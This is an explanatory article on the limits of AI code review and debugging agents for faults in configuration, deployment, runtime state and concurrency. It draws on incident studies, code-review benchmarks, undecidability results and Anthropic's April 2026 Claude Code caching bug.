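# Limits of AI code review and debugging for bugs that cannot be seen in the source code

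## Where software faults live and what an AI reviewer sees

A software fault, or bug, is a defect in a program, its settings or its surroundings that can cause wrong behaviour. A failure is the wrong behaviour that someone notices after the fault is triggered. A fault may sit in a program for years before something triggers it, and a setting on one machine may cause a failure on another.

Programmers have long looked for faults by reading each other's code before release. Language models now do much of that reading, often on code that another language model wrote, and they also help find the cause when a running system breaks. They mostly read source code, the text that a programmer writes. Several steps turn that text into a working system, and each one adds something that the text doesn't contain.

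### From source text to live traffic

A small online shop might have a checkout function that charges a customer's card and then saves the order. A compiler translates the function into machine instructions and may reorder or remove operations to make the program faster. The build also pulls in libraries that other people wrote. The same source code can therefore produce programs that behave differently. *CMPSCI 691ST*, a set of university lecture notes (Uppal, 2011), mentions a bug that occurs in the optimised build of a program and disappears in the debug build, because debug mode often clears memory before the program starts. If the shop's code reads a variable before setting it, the value is zero in the debug build but may be leftover data in the optimised build.

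Deployment then adds configuration, the values that engineers set outside the code, such as how many copies of the service run, where the database is, and the timeout, which is how long to wait for the card company before giving up. If the timeout is two seconds and the card company sometimes needs three, the shop will occasionally charge a customer and lose the order. A ten-second timeout would prevent this without any change to the checkout function.

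Large companies then release the change in stages. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a change can go first to a pre-production tier that imitates production with copied traffic. It then goes to a few machines or one small region, and spreads outwards while software compares the changed machines with unchanged ones. Releases are staged because, although tests before the merge catch a large fraction of defects, some appear only under production load, with production data and against the other services that production depends on. Even the pre-production tier can't fully imitate production's scale or mix of hardware.

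Live traffic brings runtime state, which exists only while the program runs and includes held locks, open transactions and the contents of memory. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* shows the GNU C compiler at a single moment, with 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them, and a run passes through millions to billions of such states. A busy service also handles many requests at once in separate threads, and the order in which their steps mix, called the interleaving, can change from one second to the next.

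### Reviewing before, debugging after

Code review happens before release, when nothing has failed yet, so the reviewer has to imagine the circumstances in which a change might go wrong. Debugging starts after a failure, when those circumstances have already occurred and have usually left traces. That's a big advantage, but the person or program doing the debugging has to search the whole system, not just one change.

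An AI reviewer is a language model that reads code or a code change and reports faults before release. It normally gets the diff (the lines added and removed), the author's description and some of the surrounding code. Some setups also let it open the rest of the repository or run the tests. It doesn't normally get the production settings, and it can't observe any running machine.

A debugging agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop to find the cause of a failure, usually has much more information than a code reviewer. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents look after live applications of 11 to 41 services. The agents can read the system's telemetry, which consists of alerts, metrics, logs and traces (records of a request's path through the services). They can also read a map of the services, the state of the cluster and the deployed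 source, and they can restart services, roll changes back or patch the code. Some of the faults arrive as plausible code changes that pass the style checks and unit tests, as a fault missed in review would.

Even so, telemetry holds only what someone chose to record. In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues studied 2,051 high-impact incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that insufficient telemetry contributed to 18% of them. In those cases, the evidence may never have existed. There is an access gap when the evidence exists but the reviewer or agent can't reach it, as with a production timeout in a repository the reviewer can't open.

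### Three meanings of "invisible"

People say that a bug is invisible in the code and can mean quite different things by it.

Some faults are in the source code but are visible only to a reader who considers the different orders in which concurrent operations can run. Suppose a couple share a bank account with £100 in it, and the bank's program checks the balance before subtracting a withdrawal. Both partners request £80 at the same moment from different cash machines. If the program checks the balance for both requests before it subtracts either withdrawal, it pays out £160. Each line does what it should, so reading line by line doesn't reveal the fault, but a reader who asks what happens when two requests run together has a good chance of finding it.

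Sometimes the fault is in a file that the reviewer never saw. On 27 April 2022, Gmail delivered mail late, or temporarily rejected it for a later retry, for some customers around the world. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) includes this incident among 950 collected from public reports. Google's engineers had changed a configuration to improve performance, but the change disrupted Gmail's traffic handling, and they rolled it back. The disruption lasted an hour and five minutes. A reviewer who had read only Gmail's program code could have correctly approved all of it.

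Sometimes the fault is not in any file. Programs prove their identity to each other with secrets, which are in effect passwords, and operators replace these from time to time. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) reports two incidents that began with such a replacement. In one, the old secret was gone before the new one became available, so for a while the system had no valid secret. That gap existed only in the running system, and reading the program's source would not have revealed it.

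Real incidents can combine faults in the source code with causes outside it. In one that Dogga and colleagues describe, a single customer sent an Azure service 60 times the load it could take. Nothing throttled the traffic, so requests began to fail. The code that handled failed requests didn't release the resources those requests had claimed, no alarm went off early, and the team couldn't see its metrics because they were hosted on the same service. A reviewer could have caught the resource leak by reading the source, without suspecting the load, which didn't appear in any file.

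### Bugs that repeat and bugs that don't

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, distinguished Bohrbugs, which are solid like Bohr's model of the atom and cause a failure every time, from Heisenbugs, which go away when you look at them. He conjectured that most faults left in mature software are Heisenbugs. Reviews, tests and months of use remove the faults that cause reliable failures, and the rest depend on rare hardware conditions, limits such as full storage, or timing.

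Gray's evidence came from one experiment, in which he went through the error logs of a spooler, a program that queues output for printers, on several dozen fault-tolerant machines from his employer, Tandem. When a process in the spooler detected a fault, it stopped and a twin process retried the operation. If the twin failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. Only one of the 132 software faults met this test. But the ratio comes from a single well-used program and covers only faults that survived testing, so it's weak evidence about the mistakes programmers make in the first place.

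Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*, use the broader term "Mandelbug", after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, for bugs whose failures are hard to reproduce. They note that testing works considerably less well against these than against Bohrbugs. The difficulty may come from the operating system, the hardware or other programs, or from a long delay between the trigger and the visible failure. For example, the software in the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in 1991 converted clock time imprecisely, and the error in its predictions grew for as long as the system ran without a reboot. The battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, put the share of Mandelbugs in the field at roughly 20 to 40%. That is far below Gray's figure, but Chillarege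 sorted bugs by what had triggered them, while Gray counted logged faults by whether a retry worked.

How hard a bug is to reproduce doesn't determine whether a reviewer can see it. The double withdrawal may take a million test runs to trigger, yet it is visible in the source code. Reading even has an advantage over testing for timing faults like this one, because each test run tries one interleaving and a reader can consider any of them. A wrong database address makes every request fail but appears nowhere in the diff.

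### How many failures start outside the code

Cloud companies write a report after a serious incident, and several groups have sorted these reports by cause. The most recent count, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), covers all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform for serving AI models between April and June 2025. It places 60% in the inference engine (the program that loads a model and answers requests), 20% in infrastructure, 16% in model configuration and 4% in operations. These labels identify the component more than the cause. Timeouts and exhausted resources make up about 69% of the engine incidents, or some 42% of the total, and either can come from bad code or too much traffic. Configuration is easier to isolate, and accounts for roughly a fifth of all incidents if we include the misconfigured deployment templates that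 the study files under infrastructure.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's services from 2020 to early 2024. It traced 27.2% of high-severity incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration and 21.5% to code bugs, with customer misuse and operator errors making up the rest. The paper omits the number of incidents because of company policy, so it's hard for an outsider to tell how reliable these percentages are.

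*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues, covers 152 high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, according to a talk of the same title by Satarin (2023). Tian and colleagues used the paper's distribution of causes to schedule the faults in their benchmark: 27.0% code bugs, 12.5% configuration bugs, and most of the rest in infrastructure, deployment and other services that the product depends on. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), a blog summary of work by Liu and colleagues, reports a higher share for code bugs, at about 40% of Azure's high-severity incidents over six months of 2018, or 112 incidents.

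These incidents are all Microsoft's. Evidence from elsewhere is thinner, but it also points to configuration. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) reports that configuration errors were the most common cause that Azure and Google Cloud gave for their own outages in 2020, though about 46% of the reports gave no cause. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) finds that the changes Wikimedia engineers make after incidents fall disproportionately in configuration-heavy repositories.

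Reading code may still help with the majority of incidents that carry some other label. Dogga and colleagues found about 3.6 contributing factors per incident, and only a quarter of incidents had just one. The overloaded Azure service, for example, was recorded as a load problem even though the incident also involved a leak. The labels are also unreliable. When the same group rechecked 1,241 of them, 29% were wrong.

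None of these counts has a top-level category for concurrency. Dogga and colleagues classify race conditions, faults that depend on timing between threads, as code bugs, and Liu and colleagues treat timing bugs as one class of software bug. Concurrency bugs therefore presumably account for some fraction of the incidents attributed to code bugs, but these breakdowns don't show how large a fraction.

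### Scoring a reviewer

Three measures recur in tests of AI reviewers. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 code changes, of which 100 contain a fault.

| | Reviewer reports a fault | Reviewer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change has a fault | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Change has no fault | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports (60 of 100, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that it reports as faulty (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of its reports that are real faults (60 of 150, or 40%).

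Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 changes of which only 20 are faulty, it catches 12 and raises 98 false alarms. Its detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged, but its precision has dropped to about 11%. Programmers soon stop reading reports from a tool like that. KL and colleagues saw that engineers at Meta stopped investigating alarms from automated checks when most of them were false.

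Published figures don't always use these denominators. Chen and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of 11.0% for the automated monitors on generative-AI services, but they divide false alarms by total alarms. By the definitions used here, the monitors have a precision of 89%, and their false-alarm rate is unknown.

A detection rate also depends on which faults the test includes. If all of them are in the text the reviewer receives, a score of 90% doesn't measure how well the reviewer finds faults outside it, such as a wrong timeout in another repository or a secret that becomes unavailable while it is still needed.

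## What reading the source code can and cannot settle

Suppose the online shop e-mails each customer a summary every morning. A scheduler inside the program keeps the list of jobs in memory, and a lock stops two threads from taking the same job. The lock works only within one running copy of the program. If the shop starts a second copy to handle more traffic, that copy has its own list and its own lock, and every customer gets the e-mail twice. The number of copies is set in a deployment file that the reviewer doesn't have.

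### Same source, same verdict

Whether a deployment fails depends on both the source code and its surroundings, meaning the configuration, the environment and the runtime state. A reviewer who sees only the source code has to give the same verdict on a shop running one copy of the program and a shop running two. If one deployment fails and the other doesn't, that verdict will be wrong for one of them.

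Language models have some randomness, so a reviewer might flag the scheduler on one run and pass it on the next. This randomness doesn't help it distinguish failing deployments from working ones. Let *q* be the chance that the reviewer flags this source. The reviewer reads the same material for both shops, so *q* is the same for both. On average it flags a share *q* of the failing deployments and a share *q* of the working ones, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. A more capable model might have a different *q*, but its two rates would still be equal.

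Now suppose 1,000 shops use this scheduler, and 40% of them run two copies.

| Reviewer's policy | Faults caught (of 400) | False alarms (of 600) | Precision | Correct verdicts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 400 | 600 | 40% | 400 |
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | undefined | 600 |
| Toss a coin (average) | 200 | 300 | 40% | 500 |
| Read the deployment file | 400 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

Without the deployment file, any reviewer that flags the scheduler has an average precision of 40%, because 40% of shops run two copies. A reviewer that flags it with probability *q* is correct in 0.6 − 0.2*q* of cases on average, so a reviewer that never flags it scores best but misses every fault. Always flagging is better if a missed fault does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. But the reviewer can't learn the harm from either error, or the 40%, from the source code.

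The two rates have to be equal only for a single fixed source. Across many programs, a reviewer can do better because source code often contains hints about where it will run. For example, a program that imports a cluster-management library is more likely to run in several copies than a hobbyist's script. A reviewer can use these hints to score well on tests without understanding much about the fault.

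*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined popular datasets in which a model reads one function and answers whether it has a security flaw. The paper found that more than 90% of the functions couldn't be judged without further context. For example, one function divides by a number that its caller supplies and crashes if the number is zero, but the function's code doesn't show whether any caller ever supplies zero. Published models still scored well on these datasets, and a simple classifier that used only word counts got comparable scores.

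### Missing files and missing facts

The context that those functions lack is often just more source code. For *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the bodies of 138 vulnerable functions, with a summary of each confirmed defect, and asked whether the body alone was enough to reach the verdict. For 99 of them, it answered that evidence from another function was needed. This is one model's judgement, but it agrees with Risse and colleagues' finding that a single function usually provides too little context.

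A reviewer with the whole repository can look up values defined in other files. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much that would help. It describes an analyser that reads one file at a time, looking for careless calls to language models, such as calls with no timeout. Of the analyser's 86 errors, 60 involved values that came from other files or passed through variables and wrappers it couldn't follow. Another 14 involved configuration that the analysed program loads at runtime or from another module.

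If the shop keeps its deployment file in the repository, the number of copies becomes part of *s*, and the reviewer can tell the two kinds of shop apart. But the file may not match what is running. An engineer can start a second copy by hand, and many deployment systems start the new copy before stopping the old one during an update. Two copies then run for a minute or so, long enough to send the e-mails twice, even if the file specifies one.

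### Warnings, questions and stricter code

The argument so far applies when the reviewer must answer yes or no about a particular deployment. A reviewer can instead report that the scheduler will send duplicates *if* more than one copy runs. This claim is about *s* alone, and it's true for all 1,000 shops. Someone who has the deployment file can then check the condition.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) introduces Creed, a tool that produces reports of this kind. Creed prompts a language model to list what a function does, what the developer must have assumed, and when each assumption would break. In one case, a sign-in function returned the same error for an unknown e-mail address as for a wrong password, so that attackers couldn't find out who had an account. But the function hashed the password, which is slow, only if the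 account existed. An attacker could tell the two cases apart by timing the replies, if the difference was large enough to measure.

Creed correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities and produced 7.9 findings for each one it explained. Liu and Böhme count every other finding as a false alarm in this figure, though they thought many looked reasonable. A person still has to read every finding. Almost any code fails under some condition, such as a full disk, and a reviewer that lists every condition will make the important ones hard to find.

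Models may also have the opposite problem and leave out a condition that they understand. For *The Bug That Shipped*, KatanaLarp (2026) asked five language models to write a scheduler and then review it. The models added a lock unprompted, but it protected only a single copy of the scheduler. In open-ended reviews, four of the five never mentioned that two copies would run every job twice, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. When KatanaLarp asked what would happen with two copies, all five explained the fault every time. That question was leading, and KatanaLarp gives no false-alarm rate for it, so the 100% is probably an overestimate of the models' ability. The models also date from March 2026, and newer ones may mention more without being asked. But missing information can't explain the low figures, because the fault was in code that the models had just written.

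A reviewer could also ask for the missing fact before giving a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that models rarely do this. The researchers gave a GPT-5.5 coding agent the complete kernel source and 200 automated warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. The agent could dismiss a warning, keep it or abstain. It dismissed 18 of the real bugs and abstained once. When the researchers told it to be especially careful not to dismiss real bugs, it still dismissed 11 and abstained four times. All five abstentions were on real bugs, but the agent abstained far too rarely.

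Finally, the reviewer can require code that works with any number of copies. Each copy could try to write "summary for this customer, this date" to a shared database that accepts only one such entry, and send the e-mail only if the write succeeds. But the program then depends on the database being available, and a shop that will only ever run one copy has to maintain a safeguard it doesn't need. In practice, code described as "safe in every environment" is safe across the range of environments that someone has thought about.

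### What can happen and what did happen

All of these warnings concern what can happen. The source code is much less useful for working out what happened in a particular failure.

Suppose a customer complains that she got two summaries on Tuesday. The source code shows that running two copies of the scheduler could cause this. It may also show that the program retries when the mail server is slow to confirm a message, or that the customer table permits duplicate entries, either of which could have the same result. To find out which of these happened, the investigator needs Tuesday's logs or some other record of which copy of the scheduler sent each message.

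*What Are Race Conditions?* (Netzer and Miller, 1992) makes this distinction precise for concurrent programs. An actual execution consists of the events that occurred, their order in time, and how data passed between them. Feasible executions are other executions the program could have performed on the same input. A feasible data race is one that could occur in some feasible execution, even if the recorded run had no problems.

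Finding exactly the feasible races, meaning those that could happen when the program runs, is NP-hard, so every known method can take an enormous amount of time in the worst case. Practical tools therefore look for apparent races, which they infer from the program's locks and other synchronisation while ignoring what it computes. That can produce false alarms. For example, one thread might fill a buffer and then, holding a lock, set a flag to show that the buffer is ready. A second thread takes the same lock, checks the flag, and reads the buffer only if the flag is set. The lock alone would let the second thread go first, so the two uses of the buffer look like a race. But if the second thread went first, it would find the flag unset and wouldn't read the buffer.

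Even whether something can happen depends on the build, and Li and colleagues specify a build before they define a reachable error.

### Counting interleavings

Concurrency within a single program is difficult to review even when all the relevant code is in view, because the code can run in a great many orders. This differs from the scheduler case, where the reviewer lacks a fact.

Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, one for each choice of which ten of the twenty positions belong to the first thread. *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Musuvathi and Qadeer, 2007) gives the general formula for *n* threads of *k* steps each, (*nk*)!/(*k*!)ⁿ. A third thread of ten steps raises the count to about 5.6 trillion, and two threads of 100 steps each can interleave in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways.

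Musuvathi and Qadeer made the search manageable by limiting the number of preemptions, in which the system interrupts a thread that could have continued. If *n* threads of *k* steps each never have to wait for each other, there are at most C(*nk*, *c*) × (*n* + *c*)! executions with *c* preemptions, where C(*nk*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose the interruption points. For two threads of 100 steps and two preemptions, the maximum is 477,600 executions, which a computer can easily check. Their tools found nine previously unknown bugs in real programs, and none needed more than two preemptions. ESBMC, a program checker, combines a similar limit with methods for skipping equivalent orders and recognising states it has already visited.

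Some bugs need more. Qadeer and Rehof (2005), in *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software*, describe one in a system that managed transactions and kept a linked list of those that might time out:

1. A client thread checks that its transaction is still on the list.
2. A timer thread takes the transaction off the list and clears one of its two links.
3. The client thread sees that the other link isn't empty and prepares to follow it.
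4. The timer thread clears that link too.
5. The client thread follows the empty link and crashes.

This takes four preemptions, which are switches away from a thread that could have continued, so a search limited to two would miss it. A person can still follow the whole sequence by reading two short methods, and the fix is to hold the lock for a few more lines. A reviewer doesn't have to enumerate every interleaving if it can spot the two or three operations that matter. The next sections cover the evidence on how often current models can do this.

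### Why undecidability doesn't stop bug-finding

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. People sometimes take this to mean that automatic bug-finding is hopeless, but the theorem only rules out an algorithm that is right about every program.

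No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will send a duplicate e-mail. Suppose a program runs an arbitrary computation M that sends no e-mail, and then sends the same e-mail twice. The program sends a duplicate exactly when M finishes. We could therefore use a perfect detector of duplicate e-mails to determine whether any computation finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The theorem also applies to language models, because they are algorithms.

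Concurrency brings a further obstacle. Ramalingam (2000), in *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can, for all programs, both match every function call with its own return and respect exactly the order that synchronisation imposes, even for the simplest questions. *Reasoning About Threads Communicating via Locks* (Kahlon, Ivančić and Gupta, 2005) explains that the difficulty comes entirely from combining threads, each of which is easy to analyse by itself. Suppose two threads contain functions that call themselves, and the threads must meet at certain points before either can go on. Each thread's possible sequences of meetings form a context-free language, the kind that describes nested brackets. Both threads can reach the end only if their two languages have a sequence in common, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of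 languages.

Both theorems rule out a tool that always finishes and is always right. They allow a tool that is right about most programs people write, or one that sometimes answers "unknown". *Static Program Analysis*, lecture notes based on those of Tom Reps, describes the usual compromise, in which only one of the tool's two answers is definite. For example, "no fault" might be a guarantee, while "fault" means only that the tool couldn't rule one out.

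Kahlon and colleagues showed that the problem also becomes efficiently solvable when programs are restricted to threads that interact only through locks and always release the most recently acquired lock first, as most real programs do. They used the method to find races in Daisy, a small file system written as a test case. In one, two threads working on different files could update the same unprotected byte of the table that records which disk blocks are in use. *Sound Static Deadlock Analysis for C/Pthreads (Extended Version)* (Kroening, Poetzl and colleagues, 2016) presents an analysis that misses no deadlocks (threads stuck waiting for each other's locks) in C programs whose behaviour the language standard defines, and that proves many programs free of them.

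An intern who had the deployment file could answer the scheduler question in seconds. Without that file, even a reviewer that could solve the halting problem would still have 40% precision, so neither theorem has much to do with this case.

For faults that the source does determine, a language model can work with an analyser of this one-sided kind. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a small program around each suspicious piece of driver code, which a conventional analyser then checked. Their system dismissed a warning only when the analyser had ruled the error out. It dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. It could still dismiss a real bug, because the small program might leave out the execution that triggers it, and the system's checks catch only the common ways this happens. The system also left people 22 more false alarms to inspect than when the same model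 made the decisions as a coding agent.

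## AI review of code changes

Suppose a programmer changes an online shop's checkout function so that it retries a payment once if the card company doesn't answer in time. The two-second timeout is set in a configuration file in another repository, but the card company sometimes takes three seconds to answer. When it does, both payments go through and the customer pays twice. An AI reviewer could catch this bug before release, but it could also miss it at any of several steps in the review.

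### From diff to comment

A review tool first collects the material that the model will read, which is at minimum the diff, usually with the change's title and description. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt for a reviewer that works from this minimum. The prompt asks for bugs, unhandled edge cases, security holes and performance problems, and each finding must have a file, a line number, an explanation and a severity. For the checkout change, the model would see the new retry but not the timeout. It could still warn that a payment that timed out may have gone through, but it couldn't tell whether two seconds is long enough.

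Other tools collect more information. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches the repository for related code, runs a linter (a program that flags suspicious patterns) and divides the review among 11 specialised sub-agents.

Some tools let the model choose which files to read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested agents that could open any file in a copy of the whole repository. The agents could also run the code, but they rarely did. Claude Opus 5, which found the most bugs, ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. An agent like this might find the shop's timeout if it were in the same repository, but the shop keeps it in another one, which the agent doesn't have.

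Next, the model writes candidate findings. Some tools make a single pass, while others give the model its own review and ask what it missed. Pereira and colleagues tried this second pass on four models, and it raised each one's detection rate, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Yang and colleagues got a 4.7% improvement from using several agents, but this cost more than five times as much. Prompting one agent to explore more widely gave an improvement of up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more.

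Only some of these candidates reach the programmer, and the prompt is often the first filter. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) told models to report only issues they could trace to a specific line of the text provided, and not to invent behaviour the text didn't show. Rules like these reduce made-up faults, but they also discourage a warning about the shop's payments, because nothing in the text shows the card company answering late.

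A second program may then check the comments. *HalluJudge* (2026), tested at Atlassian, looks for comments that don't fit the code context, so that a tool can drop them before a developer sees them. A correct comment about a timeout in another repository could fail such a check. Finally, the tool may rank the remaining findings by severity and show only the top few. This probably hides few correct findings, since 89% of the correct findings in Yang and colleagues' tests were among the first three.

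Even a correct review comment may have no effect. Zhang and colleagues examined 518,000 merged pull requests (accepted code changes) with comments from a review bot. More than half showed no human activity after the review. The programmers may have disagreed with the comments, or never read them.

Failing to collect relevant material at the start harms a review most, because rereading, pooling and ranking can't restore a fact that the tool never collected. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. Their 11-agent tool found 48 known issues (35%) with each of three combinations of models, though not the same 48 each time. With a simpler tool that made a single pass over the diff and nearby code, detection varied by 15 percentage points across four model families. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 11-agent tool's fixed search step limited what any model could find. But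 each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the exact tie is partly luck.

### How many faults the tools find

Measuring how well AI reviewers detect bugs requires code changes with known bugs. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the history of open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the merge. The other half surfaced later, and the researchers traced them to the changes that introduced them. They didn't tell the agents that the changes contained bugs, and three language models voted on whether any of an agent's comments matched the known bug. Pereira and colleagues did something similar with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues and fixes from Python projects.

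*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter criteria.

| Test | What counts as a fault | What the reviewer gets | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that people found and fixed, in 1,000 open-source changes | Whole repository; can run code | 72% within five comments (Claude Opus 5) |
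| Shen and colleagues | Wrong patches that pass the usual tests | Whole repository; can run code | 55% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Issues that developers fixed after the review | Depends on the product | 50% (CodeRabbit) |
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 defects in Python projects | Diff, title and description | 34% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Kumar | Issues that human reviewers raised in 100 changes | Diff and a short summary | 31% (DeepSeek V3) |

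The lower figures come partly from older models and from AI reviewers that couldn't look anything up. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best model of February 2026 found 48% of the bugs, and the best model of July, Opus 5, found 72%. Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. The researchers built the test so that humans had caught half of the bugs, and adding Opus 5's findings raised the total to 82%.

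The 50% figure for commercial products needs more caution because Zhang and colleagues count an issue only if the developer fixed it after the review, whether or not the tool prompted the fix. A fault that the tool doesn't flag and the developer doesn't notice therefore doesn't count as a miss. The double payment could go into production and cost the shop money for a month without changing the tool's score.

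The Django result may understate the reviewers' ability. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, Shen and colleagues found that the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. As with the scheduler's number of copies, a reviewer can't know about a requirement that is in neither the issue nor the code. On the other hand, Opus 5.5 could reproduce 67% of the new lines in the official fixes from the issue text alone, so it had probably seen many of those fixes in training.

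AI review also performs worse on larger changes. Zhang and colleagues combined detection rate and precision into one score, which was nearly 28 points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of at most 50. Almost all of the drop came from missed faults.

### Faults outside the diff

Yang and colleagues found that the odds of an agent detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when the diff alone showed it, after allowing for the size of the change, the severity of the bug and other factors. When they ran the test on 800 changes from two very large private repositories, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained just a fifth of the drop. The models may also have lacked specialist knowledge of the company's products, and they can't have seen its code in training.

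More context doesn't always improve AI code review. Kumar tested eight models with a diff and summary, both alone and with extracts from related code and tests. Every model scored worse with the extracts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score more than halved on issues that depended on unchanged code in the same file, where the extra code should have helped. However, even the longest prompts were only about 2,500 tokens (roughly 2,000 words), and the models couldn't request anything else. The results are therefore a reason to be careful about pasting in fragments, but they aren't much evidence against letting an agent search for what it needs.

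*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) adds that current tools struggle when evidence of a defect emerges over several rounds of discussion and revision. This often happens when a reviewer has to ask how a service is deployed.

Few tests report results by the classes of fault that matter here, and none of the five in the table gives separate detection rates for concurrency, configuration and cross-service faults. Pereira and colleagues have a category for concurrency, but none of their 174 defects is in it. Their closest group to cross-service faults contains 19 defects in how components, or a program and its surroundings, fit together. The best reviewer found 37% of these, which is close to its overall rate, but the sample is small and the projects are mostly Python libraries and frameworks.

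The first version of that benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), reported that all its agents missed every memory fault, and gave as the reason that such faults usually show up in traces of a running program. The revised set has only one memory fault, and one of three judges credited GPT-5-mini with finding it. Neither result is strong evidence about memory faults in general.

The way researchers build these tests also excludes many faults. Yang and colleagues and Pereira and colleagues both start from a fix and find the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix altered. If the shop's engineers stopped the double payments by raising the timeout in the other repository, this method would never lead back to the checkout change. Pereira and colleagues also used a language model to discard cases that needed outside context. The 72% therefore applies only to faults that people repaired in the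 source code under review.

### The Claude Code caching bug

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes a bug that Anthropic's own automated review missed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but a conversation drops out of the cache after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that there would be less to reprocess.

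Instead, the code deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request made Anthropic's servers keep only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was doing and why, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

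The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Unlike the compiler fault behind some of the company's problems in 2025, this bug was in ordinary source code. But it involved the interaction between Claude Code and the service it calls, and it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A test lasting a few minutes would not trigger it unless the test faked the clock.

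Engineers also had trouble reproducing the bug. Anthropic was running an unrelated experiment on its internal servers, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Users were also complaining about a separate change, which had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

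Afterwards, Anthropic ran its review tool again on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. When given the repositories needed for complete context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is some evidence that model strength matters, because Opus 4.6 apparently had the same material. The evidence that the extra repositories helped is weaker. Anthropic reports no run of Opus 4.7 without them, so Opus 4.7 might have found the bug anyway.

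When Anthropic ran this test, its engineers already knew which pull requests were faulty and which repositories mattered, which nobody knows during an ordinary review. They don't report how many times they ran each model, or how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on harmless changes when given the same extra material. Anthropic also sells the model and the review tool. Still, it took the result seriously enough to start adding support for extra repositories to the tool. It also planned to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, which would help it notice faults that internal experiments hide.

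### False alarms in use

Precision is harder to measure than detection, because a comment that doesn't match the known fault may still be right. Most studies use a substitute, such as whether developers acted on the comment.

By that measure, the best product in Zhang and colleagues' ranking, Cubic Dev AI, had a precision of 75.5% in spring 2026. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the ranking, and two work for companies whose tools are in it. This conflict of interest is milder than usual in this field, where vendors' own benchmarks consistently put the vendor's tool first. When Zhang and colleagues had experts read 150 comments from various tools, the experts thought 61% identified real issues.

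Figures from companies that use these tools look similar but are hard to interpret. Developers at the manufacturer Beko resolved 73.8% of automated comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites this figure and distinguishes between closing a discussion thread, applying a suggested edit and repairing the fault. *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a security reviewer, had acceptance rates of 84% for C and C++ and 71% for Java on one production line, but the trial lasted only a week.

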